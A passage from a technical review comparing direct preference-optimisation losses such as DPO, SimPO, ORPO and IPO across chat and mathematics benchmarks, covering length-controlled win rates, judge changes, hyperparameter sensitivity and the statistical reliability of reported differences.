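Reinforcement learning has spread to tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. GRPO needs no value function, and checkable tasks need no learned reward model, which removes two of PPO's main burdens. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes choosing checkable rewards over human feedback because every training prompt had a programmatic check. Training therefore needed no reward model, whose errors could have misled the policy.

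Other developers combine the two approaches in different orders:

| Model | Training after pretraining | Source of preference pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Strong and weak Qwen3 models |
| Ministral 3 Instruct (2026) | SFT, online DPO | The policy's own answers |
| Ministral 3 Reasoning (2026) | SFT, GRPO, online DPO | The policy's own answers |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | SFT, reinforcement learning | None |

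The Olmo team uses DPO to improve reasoning after imitation has stopped helping and before reinforcement learning begins. They omit the KL penalty from reinforcement learning and report that this didn't cause over-optimisation. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which tests a different network design, reuses Olmo 3's pairs and ends its preliminary instruction training with DPO.

After reinforcement learning, Mistral's reasoning models solved hard problems but were weaker in ordinary conversation, so Mistral trained them further with online DPO. It gave the reward model only the final answer, without the reasoning. The extra training substantially raised the chat scores of the 14- and 8-billion-parameter models. The 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve significantly on public benchmarks, but it did better in Mistral's internal human evaluations, so Mistral released the version trained with online DPO.

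These reports cover only open models. Djuhera and colleagues point out that most developers of the leading closed models don't disclose their preference data. In open models, direct losses remain useful mainly for improving qualities that a program can't check, such as tone and helpfulness, and for learning from a stronger model's answers with little compute when copying them no longer works.

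## The standard benchmarks and what their scores show (2024–2026)

Many comparisons of preference losses use the test setup that Meng and colleagues popularised with SimPO in 2024. Researchers train models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on public data, then use a stronger language model to judge the trained models' answers to three sets of questions. Meng and colleagues also released the models they had trained with each loss, so other groups could retest them. By 2026 some had done so with newer judges, and their results conflict.

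### The training data and the three benchmarks

The routine has two versions. In the Base version, researchers start with a model trained only to predict text, such as Llama 3 8B or Mistral 7B. They run SFT on UltraChat-200k, a set of ChatGPT-generated conversations, and then train for one pass on UltraFeedback's preference pairs. In the Instruct version, they start with a chat model its developer has already trained to follow instructions. The model writes five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, and a small ranking model picks the best and worst to form a pair. This makes the data closer to on-policy, although the model generates the answers only once.

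The benchmarks differ in their questions and in how the judge scores the answers:

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 805, from five datasets | 500, mostly technical problems | 80, in eight categories |
| Judge in 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| Rival answers | GPT-4 Turbo's | An early GPT-4's | None |
| Score | Win rate, raw and length-controlled | Win rate | Average rating from 1 to 10 |

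AlpacaEval 2 includes some very easy questions, such as which language people speak in Argentina. Arena-Hard is meant to have harder ones. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes how Arena-Hard's developers filtered crowdsourced prompts for seven qualities, such as specificity and the need for problem-solving. An evaluation cost about $20, and the results agreed 98.6% with the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two anonymous models' answers.

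In MT-Bench, the judge scores each answer on its own, including the answer to a follow-up question. Meng and colleagues found that the scores barely differed between models trained with different losses. They attributed this to the small number of questions and the lack of direct comparisons between answers.

A benchmark that agrees closely with Chatbot Arena may still be unable to rank losses. Chatbot Arena ranks models from many developers, and these models vary widely in ability. It is much harder to tell apart two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter model that differ only in the last stage of training.

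### How length control works

AlpacaEval's judge tends to prefer longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) corrects for this with a logistic regression, which predicts the judge's choice on each question:

$$P(\text{win} \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\theta + \phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the tested model's general advantage over the rival model, and $\Delta L$ is the length of its answer minus that of the rival's. Dividing by $s$, the standard deviation of these differences, puts them on a common scale. The last term allows for the question's difficulty, $\gamma_x$, which may affect the two models differently. The tanh function levels off at 1 and −1, so an extremely long answer gains little more than a fairly long one.

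After fitting the regression, the benchmark's software sets the length term to zero, recalculates the probability for each question and takes the average. The result estimates how often the model would win if both answers were equally long. Suppose on one question the model term is −1, the length term is 0.6 and the difficulty term is 0. The predicted chance of winning is $\sigma(-0.4)$, or 40%. Without the length term, it falls to $\sigma(-1)$, or 27%.

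Length control raised AlpacaEval's correlation with Chatbot Arena to 0.98. Closed models often rose in the ranking because they wrote shorter answers, while the models that fell most were open ones trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. This fits the suspicion that open models had exploited the judge's bias towards longer answers.

Length control can reverse the order of two losses. With Mistral 7B Instruct, Meng and colleagues measured a raw win rate of 28.8% for CPO and 24.9% for DPO, but CPO's answers were 79% longer. After length control, CPO had 23.8% and DPO 26.8%. CPO scored highest of all the losses on Arena-Hard, where scores were not adjusted for length. Length control does not remove other biases, such as a preference for headings and lists.

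### SimPO's results in 2024

For Llama 3 8B in the Base version, Meng and colleagues reported these scores, with 95% confidence intervals for Arena-Hard:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard v0.1 | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.2% | 4.6% | 3.3% (2.6–4.0) | 5.2 |
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% (14.1–18.1) | 6.5 |
| IPO | 14.4% | 14.2% | 17.8% (16.0–19.5) | 6.5 |
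| KTO | 14.2% | 12.4% | 12.5% (10.9–14.2) | 6.3 |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 10.6% | 10.8% (9.6–12.3) | 6.1 |
| R-DPO | 17.6% | 14.4% | 17.2% (15.7–18.5) | 6.6 |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% (21.6–25.4) | 6.6 |

In Meng and colleagues' comparison, every loss scored much higher than SFT alone, and SimPO did best. Across the four main settings (two models, each in a Base and an Instruct version), its largest leads over DPO were 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 7.5 on Arena-Hard. Most of the other losses had no consistent advantage over DPO. Meng and colleagues tuned every loss, but they tried twelve combinations of SimPO's own hyperparameters and only three values of DPO's beta.

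SimPO's lead was smaller when the starting model and the data were better. When a stronger reward model chose the pairs for Llama 3 8B Instruct, DPO and SimPO both had a raw win rate of 47.5%. On Arena-Hard, DPO scored 35.2% and SimPO 36.5%. SimPO kept a clear lead only in the length-controlled win rate, with 53.7% to DPO's 48.2%, because its answers were shorter.

Meng and colleagues also submitted a Gemma 2 9B model trained with SimPO to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by human votes. It ranked 25th, compared with 36th for the original model. They didn't submit a DPO version, so the votes show that the training improved the model but not whether SimPO was better than DPO. On Arena-Hard, the SimPO version scored 59.1% and the DPO version scored 58.9%.

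Higher chat scores sometimes came with lower scores on other abilities. In the Base version, Llama 3's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, fell from 46.3% after SFT to 38.7% after DPO and 31.5% after SimPO. The learning rate also affected both kinds of score. In a separate experiment with Llama 3 8B Instruct, the rate that gave SimPO a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% on AlpacaEval 2 lowered the GSM8K score from 78.5% to 57.4%. At less than half that rate, the GSM8K score was 77.9%, but the win rate was only 38.8%.

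### New judges, conflicting scores

In October 2026, Qu, Han and colleagues published new Arena-Hard scores for the released Llama 3 8B Base models in *LSC-DPO*, which tests their own version of DPO that adjusts beta during training. They couldn't reproduce the old Arena-Hard procedure because OpenAI had retired the version of GPT-4 Turbo that served as the judge. They used GPT-4.1 instead, on both the v0.1 prompts and the harder v2.0 prompts, where the rival answers come from OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

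SFT alone beat every preference loss in both tests. This contradicts the 2024 results, and also those of Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, who had used GPT-4.1 to judge the same released models in February:

| Training | v0.1, GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (February 2026) | v0.1, GPT-4.1 (October 2026) | v2.0, GPT-4.1 (October 2026) |
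|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 3.3% | 3.9% | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 5.8% or 11.6% | 12.8% | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 23.4% | 20.2% | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 15.9% | 20.4% | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 17.2% | 18.9% | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 17.8% | 20.6% | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 10.8% | 14.4% | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 12.5% | 17.6% | 10.3% | 0.7% |

Two tables in the SimPO paper give different scores for CPO. The February figures count only outright wins. Counting each tie as half a win raises them to 7.8% for SFT, 31.2% for DPO and 32.5% for SimPO, and SFT is still last by a wide margin.

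Afanasyev and Iov, whose loss SLIME also dates from February 2026, trained newer and smaller models themselves. They used Arena-Hard with answers from Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model, as the rival, because o3-mini was too strong:

| Model | SFT | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.5% | 11.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 32.1% | 39.0% | 25.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.6% | 11.8% | 0.7% |

DPO again improved on SFT, this time in all three models. SimPO matched SFT on one model and did worse on the other two. SimPO's weaker results may be due more to poor settings than to the loss itself. Afanasyev and Iov used a target margin of 0.2 for all three models, below the range Meng and colleagues searched, and trained mostly small add-on matrices instead of all the weights.

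DPO beat SFT in both February papers, contrary to the October re-test. SimPO roughly equalled DPO in Pang and colleagues' tests but did worse than DPO in Afanasyev and Iov's.

SimPO's lead on AlpacaEval 2 hasn't been stable either. Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *ConfPO*, scored the released models with a different GPT-4 Turbo set-up, which agrees with people more often, but they retrained SimPO. Qu and colleagues retrained every loss. The length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B Base are:

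| Source | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | 18.2% | 22.0% | 3.8 |
| Yoon and colleagues | 25.4% | 27.0% | 1.6 |
| Pang and colleagues | 9.4% | 6.8% | −2.6 |
| Qu and colleagues | 19.2% | 19.7% | 0.5 |

In Qu and colleagues' experiments with a newer model, Qwen3 8B, DPO was slightly ahead, with 17.2% against 16.8%. On both models, every loss had a higher length-controlled win rate than SFT, except ORPO on Llama 3. So even within their paper, SFT came first only in the Arena-Hard re-test.

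### Why did SFT score so well?

Qu and colleagues conclude that scores from the new judge may not be comparable with the old ones. The change of judge can't be the whole explanation, because SFT came last when Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark. Also, between 2024 and October 2026, SFT's score rose by 23 points, while the score for every other loss in the table except CPO moved by less than five. If the new judge rated preference-trained models more harshly, their scores should have fallen instead of staying almost the same.

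Answer length doesn't explain the rankings either. In the 2024 tests, the SFT model wrote the shortest answers on Arena-Hard, so a judge biased towards short answers might have favoured it. But KTO wrote the next shortest answers in the table and came last, while CPO and SimPO wrote the longest and came second and third.

None of these studies tested answer style directly, but it is reasonable to suspect that style affected the 2024 scores. GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback and a later GPT-4 judged the trained models, so the scores may partly measure how well a model had learned GPT-4's preferences. Meng and colleagues give an example from the question about Argentina. One model replied with a single correct sentence about Spanish. Another added a numbered list of facts about the local dialect, which they considered better because it was more detailed and better formatted. One item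 on the list is partly wrong, since the "sh" sound it attributes to the letters c and z belongs to ll and y. A newer judge might give less credit for lists, but this too should have affected Pang and colleagues' results, and it should have lowered the scores of the preference-trained models.

Another possibility is that preference training weakened the technical skills that Arena-Hard tests and UltraFeedback rarely covers. The fall in GSM8K scores supports this in general, but the differences between losses don't fit it. ORPO was the only loss in the 2024 table that improved Llama 3's mathematics score, to 50.0%, yet it scored poorly in the re-test. SimPO lost 15 points in mathematics but did comparatively well in the re-test. Pang and colleagues used the same v0.1 prompts, so unfamiliar prompts could explain SFT's lead on v2.0 but not on v0.1.

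Most likely, the two groups tested different SFT models or ran the same one differently. Pang and colleagues say they used the SFT model that Meng and colleagues released. Qu and colleagues describe only the preference-trained models as coming from that release. A score of 26.4% would be surprising for a model trained only on UltraChat, but not for Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which scored 22.3% with the original judge. This is a guess, and it would not explain CPO's high score.

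The groups also seem to have generated answers differently. In 2024, length control raised the SFT model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 4.6% to 6.2%, as one would expect for short answers. In Pang and colleagues' test, length control lowered the rate from 10.2% to 3.7%, which suggests that the same model was writing much longer answers. Scoring both groups' saved SFT answers with the same judge would show whether the answers or the scoring differed.

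Until someone does that, the re-test is weak evidence that preference training makes models worse. The v2.0 result is harder to check because the February papers didn't test these models on it, but its SFT score presumably comes from the same uncertain model. Most of the preference-trained models won less than 3% of their v2.0 comparisons with o3-mini, which may be too strong a baseline to show differences between them.

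### Which differences exceed the margin of error

On Arena-Hard in 2024, SimPO's confidence interval was above those of every other loss in the table. DPO's overlapped with those of IPO, R-DPO and, barely, KTO. In the October re-test on v0.1, SFT's interval (24.5 to 28.1) was just above CPO's (21.1 to 24.0), and SimPO's (18.4 to 22.2) was just above DPO's (14.9 to 17.9). On v2.0, SFT was again clearly ahead, but SimPO and DPO were too close to separate. Pang and colleagues give no intervals for Arena-Hard, but with 500 questions, the 0.2-point difference between DPO and SimPO is far too small to matter. In Afanasyev and Iov's tests, DPO's advantage over SFT exceeded the reported uncertainty on all three models, and SimPO's deficit exceeded it on Qwen3 and Gemma 3.

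On AlpacaEval 2, each raw win rate for these models has a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. If the length-controlled rates are about as uncertain, chance is an unlikely explanation only when the rates for two losses differ by at least about 3.3 points. Of the four comparisons between SimPO and DPO on Llama 3 8B Base, only the original one shows a difference that large.

These margins mostly reflect the limited number of questions and don't include the variation between training runs, which can be larger. When Yoon and colleagues retrained SimPO with the published settings, its Arena-Hard score dropped from 23.4% to 21.1% on Llama 3 and from 16.6% to 13.8% on Mistral 7B. Both new scores are below the original 95% intervals, although small differences in the set-up could also have contributed to the drop.

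Settings can matter more than the choice of loss. Qu and colleagues found that raising DPO's beta from 0.01 to 0.1 cut its length-controlled win rate on Llama 3 from 19.2% to 8.7%. That 10.5-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the six losses in SimPO's 2024 table.

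## Controlled comparisons of the losses (2025–2026)

Settings such as beta affect results so much that a new loss can beat DPO simply because its developers tuned it more carefully. To rule this out, several groups have trained many losses with the same code, starting model and data. Some tuned each loss separately, and others gave every loss the same settings. This difference explains much of the disagreement between their results.

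### How much DPO depends on its settings

In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (October 2026), Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues kept the DPO loss fixed and varied only beta and the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They trained five Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on preference pairs from the Olmo 3 project. At 4 billion parameters they tried 18 combinations. The best model scored 295 Elo points above the worst, so it should win 84.5% of comparisons between them. This gap was larger than DPO's 176-point gain over SFT, and the worst settings left the model worse than before DPO training.

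Settings that worked well for one model often failed on another. Mahadik and colleagues used chat performance to rank the nine combinations common to all five model sizes. The rankings at 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters agreed fairly well (a correlation of 0.70), as did those from 4 to 14 billion (0.48 to 0.82). But every correlation between one of the two smallest models and one of the three largest was negative. Results also depended on the dataset. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the combination with the best overall score after training on the Olmo pairs had the worst after training on UltraFeedback.

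The DPO loss on held-out pairs was little help in choosing settings because its correlation with overall benchmark performance was only 0.14. The rankings of runs after 30% of training were a better guide and correlated at 0.63 to 0.90 with the final rankings.

Each combination had only one training run, so chance probably accounts for some of the 295-point spread. Even so, if a study trains every loss at the same learning rate and beta, its results may mostly reflect how well those values suit each loss.

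### Tuning eight losses separately

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tuned each loss over at least six values of beta and usually four learning rates. The work appeared at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, and took about 651 GPU-days. They compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones. Two of the pointwise losses were Cal-DPO and APO-zero. The others were noise contrastive alignment (NCA) and aligned supervised fine-tuning (ASFT), whose preference terms are

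$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NCA}} = -\log\sigma(\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\hat r_w) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-\hat r_l), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ASFT}} = -\log p_w - \log(1 - p_l)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward and $p$ is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, as in ORPO. NCA raises the chosen answer's implicit reward to 0.69, where the first two terms of the loss balance, and lowers the rejected answer's without limit. ASFT raises $p$ for the chosen answer and lowers it for the rejected one, without comparing the two.

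ORPO and ASFT were designed to combine SFT and preference training in one stage, so Gorbatovski and colleagues first tested whether that was a good idea. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback alone, using its chosen answers for SFT:

| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 6.7% | 3.5% |
| ORPO from the base model, with its SFT term | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
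| SFT, then ORPO without its SFT term | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

ORPO roughly matched DPO when it was trained after a separate SFT stage and without its own SFT term. Adding the separate stage alone didn't help. ORPO's preference term already raises the chosen answer's likelihood, which may make the SFT term redundant. In a later experiment, SFT on about 10% of UltraChat was enough for all eight losses to reach at least 95% of their full-data scores.

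ORPO and ASFT also had no beta parameter. Multiplying their log-odds by a tuned beta raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT.

For the main comparison, every loss started from the same SFT model, trained on UltraChat, and then trained on UltraFeedback. These are the best results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | Best beta |
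|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 10.3% | 2.6% | – |
| DPO | Pairwise | 26.8% | 19.0% | 0.003 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 28.2% | 19.1% | 0.001 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 27.7% | 21.5% | 1.0 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 28.3% | 20.9% | 0.5 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 23.2% | 15.2% | 0.0003 |
| APO-zero | Pointwise | 23.2% | 17.3% | 0.003 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 23.2% | 15.1% | 0.0003 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 20.8% | 13.5% | 0.1 |

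The four pairwise losses score too closely to rank. Their length-controlled win rates span 1.4 points, with standard errors of around 0.8, and their confidence intervals on Arena-Hard all overlap. SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points on Arena-Hard here, compared with 7.5 points in Meng and colleagues' results for Llama 3 8B.

On Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss again beat every pointwise loss on both benchmarks. Two losses of each type give an idea of the differences:

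| Loss | Type | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | – | 6.9% | 2.4% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 24.5% | 15.9% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 23.1% | 22.3% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 22.5% | 12.7% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 21.5% | 12.0% |

SimPO's lead over IPO on Arena-Hard is well beyond the margin of error, but answer length may explain some of it, because the Arena-Hard scores were not corrected for length. On AlpacaEval 2, controlling for length raised IPO's win rate by 2.7 points and slightly lowered SimPO's, so the SimPO model probably wrote longer answers.

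The best betas were low. DPO's was 0.003 on Llama, compared with the 0.1 that Rafailov and colleagues used by default. IPO's best beta, 0.001, sets a target gap of 500 between the two log-ratios, which hardly limits the gap. Cal-DPO's best beta gives the chosen answer a target log-ratio of +1,667, which is usually impossible to reach. In the worked pair from the DPO derivation, the chosen answer's log-probability under the reference model was −52, so its log-ratio can't exceed 52. IPO and Cal-DPO therefore performed best at betas that made the numerical targets distinguishing them from DPO largely ineffective.

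### Pairwise against pointwise losses

Llama 3.1 8B models trained with the pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points higher than those trained with the pointwise losses on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 4.9 points higher on Arena-Hard. They also scored 0.25 points higher on MT-Bench's ten-point scale, with the open model Kimi K2.5 as judge.

Gorbatovski and colleagues checked these gaps with a permutation test. There are 70 ways to divide eight losses into two groups of four, and the division into pairwise and pointwise produced the largest difference. The p-value is therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the smallest this test can give. The p-value was the same on every benchmark, but all the benchmarks used the same eight models, so the repeated result adds less evidence than independent replications would. The test treats each loss as one observation and ignores variation between training runs.

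Unequal tuning doesn't explain why the pairwise losses scored higher than the pointwise ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, the search covered 24 to 36 combinations of beta and learning rate for each pointwise loss, but only 7 to 24 for each pairwise one. Choosing the best of many runs inflates a score, so this should have favoured the pointwise losses. The gap also remains when each loss's three best runs are averaged, with the lowest pairwise average at 25.7% and the highest pointwise average at 22.8%.

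The eight losses differ in other ways, however, including the score they give each answer. A cleaner test keeps the score and changes only how the loss uses it. Gorbatovski and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5 models on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers. Besides log-odds, they tried two scores from earlier papers: AlphaPO's, which applies a power function to an answer's average token probability, and one from f-DPO, which uses the ratio of the answer's old probability to its new one. The figures are average success rates over six benchmarks:

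| Score | 7B, pairwise | 7B, pointwise | 14B, pairwise | 14B, pointwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds (ORPO and ASFT) | 29.7% | 29.0% | 32.8% | 30.8% |
| AlphaPO | 29.5% | 29.2% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| f-DPO | 26.7% | 26.4% | 28.4% | 27.5% |

The pairwise version did better in all six comparisons, though at 7 billion parameters each gap is too small to mean much on its own. These results are the study's best evidence that the pairwise form itself helps.

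The pairwise losses don't have a clear advantage in every setting. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on UltraFeedback, they led the pointwise losses by only 0.5 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 (p = 0.057) and were level with them on MT-Bench. When the same model was trained on Reddit summaries, seven of the eight losses produced summaries that beat the reference summaries in 90% to 93% of comparisons, and APO-zero, a pointwise loss, came first. The study also left out KTO, probably the best-known pointwise loss.

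### A possible cause of the gap

Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses waste some of a model's capacity on correcting prompt bias, in which a model can score all the answers to one prompt higher than all the answers to another. This bias doesn't change how the answers to a single prompt rank, so it doesn't affect a pairwise loss.

If a loss depends only on $r_w - r_l$, its slopes with respect to the two scores are equal and opposite, so raising both scores equally has no effect on the loss. In the worked pair, ORPO's preference term has slopes of −0.402 for the chosen answer's log-odds and +0.402 for the rejected answer's. ASFT's slopes are −0.713 and +0.212, which sum to −0.50, so its loss also falls when both scores rise by the same small amount, even though the ranking doesn't change.

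On this account, the extra work matters only at intermediate difficulty, because the model has enough capacity for it on an easy task and can't remove much of the bias with any loss on a very hard one. To test this, Gorbatovski and colleagues trained tiny networks to rank pairs of numbers, adding 0.9 to both numbers for half of the prompts. Without this bias, all the losses were equally accurate. With it, pairwise losses were more accurate in networks with three hidden units, but the difference was unclear with one unit and disappeared with more than four. The pointwise losses did remove more of the bias. In the language models, scores learned with pairwise losses retained more prompt bias at 8 billion parameters, as predicted, but results at 3 billion were mixed.

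The explanation is plausible but hard to refute, because nobody has measured in advance which combinations of model and task count as intermediate. If Gorbatovski and colleagues are right, the constraints that Cal-DPO and APO add to prevent likelihood displacement impose an unnecessary requirement on training, which a loss that ignores shifts in both scores avoids. In their experiments, the constraints did more harm than good.

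### Twenty variants at fixed settings

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (March 2026), Li compared DPO with 19 variants without tuning any of them. Li used each method to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 chat model five times on the model's own solutions to GSM8K's training problems, then tested the trained models on GSM8K's test set. DPO averaged 49.8%. ORPO came first with 53.9%, followed by DPO-Positive with 53.6%, and SimPO came last with 38.2%.

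With 19 comparisons, at least one would probably look significant by chance at the usual 0.05 threshold, so Li divided the threshold by 19 to get 0.0026. By this standard, no variant was significantly better than DPO (ORPO's p-value was 0.013), and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss is worth about 1 point, compared with about 50 for a larger model, and that developers can safely use plain DPO.

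The experiment was too small to reliably detect a difference of 1 point, although Li states that it had an 80% chance of doing so. DPO's scores had a standard deviation of 2.3 points between runs, so with five runs each, a variant had to beat DPO by roughly 6 points to pass the test. ORPO led by 4 points and did not pass. The study therefore rules out very large improvements over DPO at these settings, but it does not rule out smaller improvements that would still be useful.

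The repeated runs were also flawed because a software fault, which Li discovered, kept the training data in the same order whatever the random seed. In the 20-variant experiment, 12 variants each ended with exactly the same training loss in all five runs. Their test scores still varied, even though the models always chose the most likely next token, and the paper doesn't explain why. Li fixed the fault and retrained five methods three times each. IPO averaged 52.2% and DPO 49.1%, and every IPO run beat every DPO run. This is stronger evidence of a difference between two losses than anything in the larger experiment, although it applies to only one beta on one task.

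### SimPO's move from last to first

Li also compared a smaller set of methods on models of four sizes and found that SimPO went from worst at 1.5 billion parameters to best at 7 billion. The result depends on how the test reads an answer. The strict rule accepts only answers in the required format, while the flexible rule also finds numbers written in other ways. Dashes mark scores that Li doesn't report:

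| Training | 1.5B, strict | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 10.7% | 62.9% | 75.8% | – |
| SFT | 54.4% | 18.0% | 44.3% | 76.4% | 80.3% |
| DPO | 49.1% | 16.5% | 42.9% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| IPO | 52.2% | – | – | 81.4% | 83.1% |
| KTO | 51.2% | 15.3% | – | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| SimPO | 38.7% | 6.9% | 40.6% | 85.8% | 81.0% |

At 3 billion parameters, the strict scores mostly measure formatting. The untrained model could solve 63% of the problems but rarely wrote its answers in the required form. All three methods with a reported flexible score made the model much worse by that rule, although SFT and DPO appear to help under the strict rule. Li attributes the 68-point jump in DPO's strict score between 3 and 7 billion parameters to size, but the jump is 42 points by the flexible rule.

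At 7 billion parameters, SimPO ranks first under the strict rule but fourth of five under the flexible one, where DPO leads. Li interprets SimPO's higher strict score as a sign of exceptionally good formatting. The model may instead have kept writing after giving its answer, so that the flexible rule picked up a later number. SimPO's strict lead over DPO is also only 26 problems out of 1,319, within the margin of error for single runs.

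SimPO's poor results on the smaller models may be due to its settings. Li used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and a beta of 0.1 for SimPO, DPO, IPO and KTO at every model size, with a target margin of 0.5 for SimPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned SimPO, its best beta was between 0.5 and 2 for chat and summaries, and 20 for mathematics. They also report that Meng and colleagues recommend a target margin of half of beta, whereas Li's was five times beta. The chosen answer's average token probability has to be 1.6 times the rejected answer's to meet the recommended target, and 148 times to meet Li's.

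With such a low beta, SimPO also weights pairs almost equally. The worked pair would have a weight of 0.615, and a pair with the same gap in the wrong order would have 0.630. Training would therefore keep pushing almost as hard on pairs the model already ranks correctly. By the measure in *ECHO*, the signal would not fade to 1% of its initial strength until the gap reached about 56 per token, compared with 42 for the loss that collapsed in that paper. Li's runs were short, so the models may not have come close to collapse, but the runs were not a fair test of SimPO.

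The change in ranking could also come from using the same settings at every size. Mahadik and colleagues found that the settings that worked best for DPO reversed between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, so a shared setting could easily favour different losses on either side of that range. Li ruled out another possible cause, the use of LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of all the weights. The 7-billion-parameter models used LoRA, but switching to it at 3 billion parameters made little difference.

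The results also do not extend beyond GSM8K. On MATH, which has harder problems, the five methods that Li tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored within 0.54 points of one another. That is less than the standard error of a single score, so the different ranking on MATH is not meaningful. On three tests of general reasoning, every trained model's average stayed within 0.3 points of the original model's.

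### Online training and personalised writing

In November 2025, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues reported over 3,500 training runs with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*. They compared direct losses with reinforcement-learning methods on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogues. They used a learned reward model for both datasets, and for the summaries they also tried a simple rule-based reward instead. For each method they tried three learning rates, three KL penalty weights and three values of one further setting.

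Spangher and colleagues' top group contained DPO, IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE and best-of-N cloning. REINFORCE is an older and simpler reinforcement-learning method than PPO, and best-of-N cloning trains the model to imitate the best of several sampled answers. PPO was not in the group, although it had beaten DPO in the 2024 comparisons. But they used online DPO, so their ranking doesn't apply to DPO on a fixed dataset.

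The win rates are also imprecise. A 7-billion-parameter Gemma model compared each trained model's answers with the SFT model's on 200 prompts, and Spangher and colleagues estimate that this judge was right about 70% of the time. If its mistakes were random, a true win rate of $p$ would appear as $0.3 + 0.4p$, so a real difference of 10 points between two methods would shrink to 4. With 200 prompts, the standard error of each win rate is about 3.5 points. The judge could therefore identify methods that clearly failed but could hardly rank the good ones.

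The best settings in this study also varied by task. DPO did best with a KL weight of 0.05, the lowest value searched, on summaries with the rule-based reward, and with 0.3, the highest, in the other two tests. In all three tests, its best learning rate was the lowest one tried, so a lower rate might have been better.

Personalised writing, where the aim is to imitate a particular user, gives another ranking. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, compared five losses on two sets of Amazon reviews. They measured how many words a generated review shared with the one the user had actually written (ROUGE-1, shown here out of 100):

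| Loss | Films and TV | CDs and vinyl |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.5 | 37.1 |
| KTO | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| ORPO | 34.5 | 35.4 |
| CPO | 32.0 | 35.9 |
| IPO | 25.2 | 16.1 |

DPO scored slightly higher than KTO, but slightly lower on ROUGE-L, a related measure based on words that appear in the same order. Jin and colleagues call the comparison preliminary and describe no separate tuning for each loss. Their main experiments used a beta of 1 for DPO. If IPO had the same beta here, its target gap was 0.5, a thousandth of the target that worked best on Llama 3.1 8B, so its poor scores may be weak evidence about the loss itself.

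The choice of pairs mattered far more than the choice between DPO and KTO. In a separate test on writing research abstracts, DPO scored 24.9 when the rejected answer was a random sample from the model. With the same loss, it scored 44.8 when Jin and colleagues chose both answers from ten samples, partly by how closely each matched the user's text. The test uses the same measure, which favours this way of choosing pairs.

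### Why the rankings differ

The direction of the differences from DPO changes between studies and even within them. The table gives each loss's score minus DPO's, in points on each study's own measure:

| Comparison | IPO | SimPO | ORPO | Cal-DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B, AlpacaEval 2 | +1.4 | +0.8 | +1.4 | −3.6 | – |
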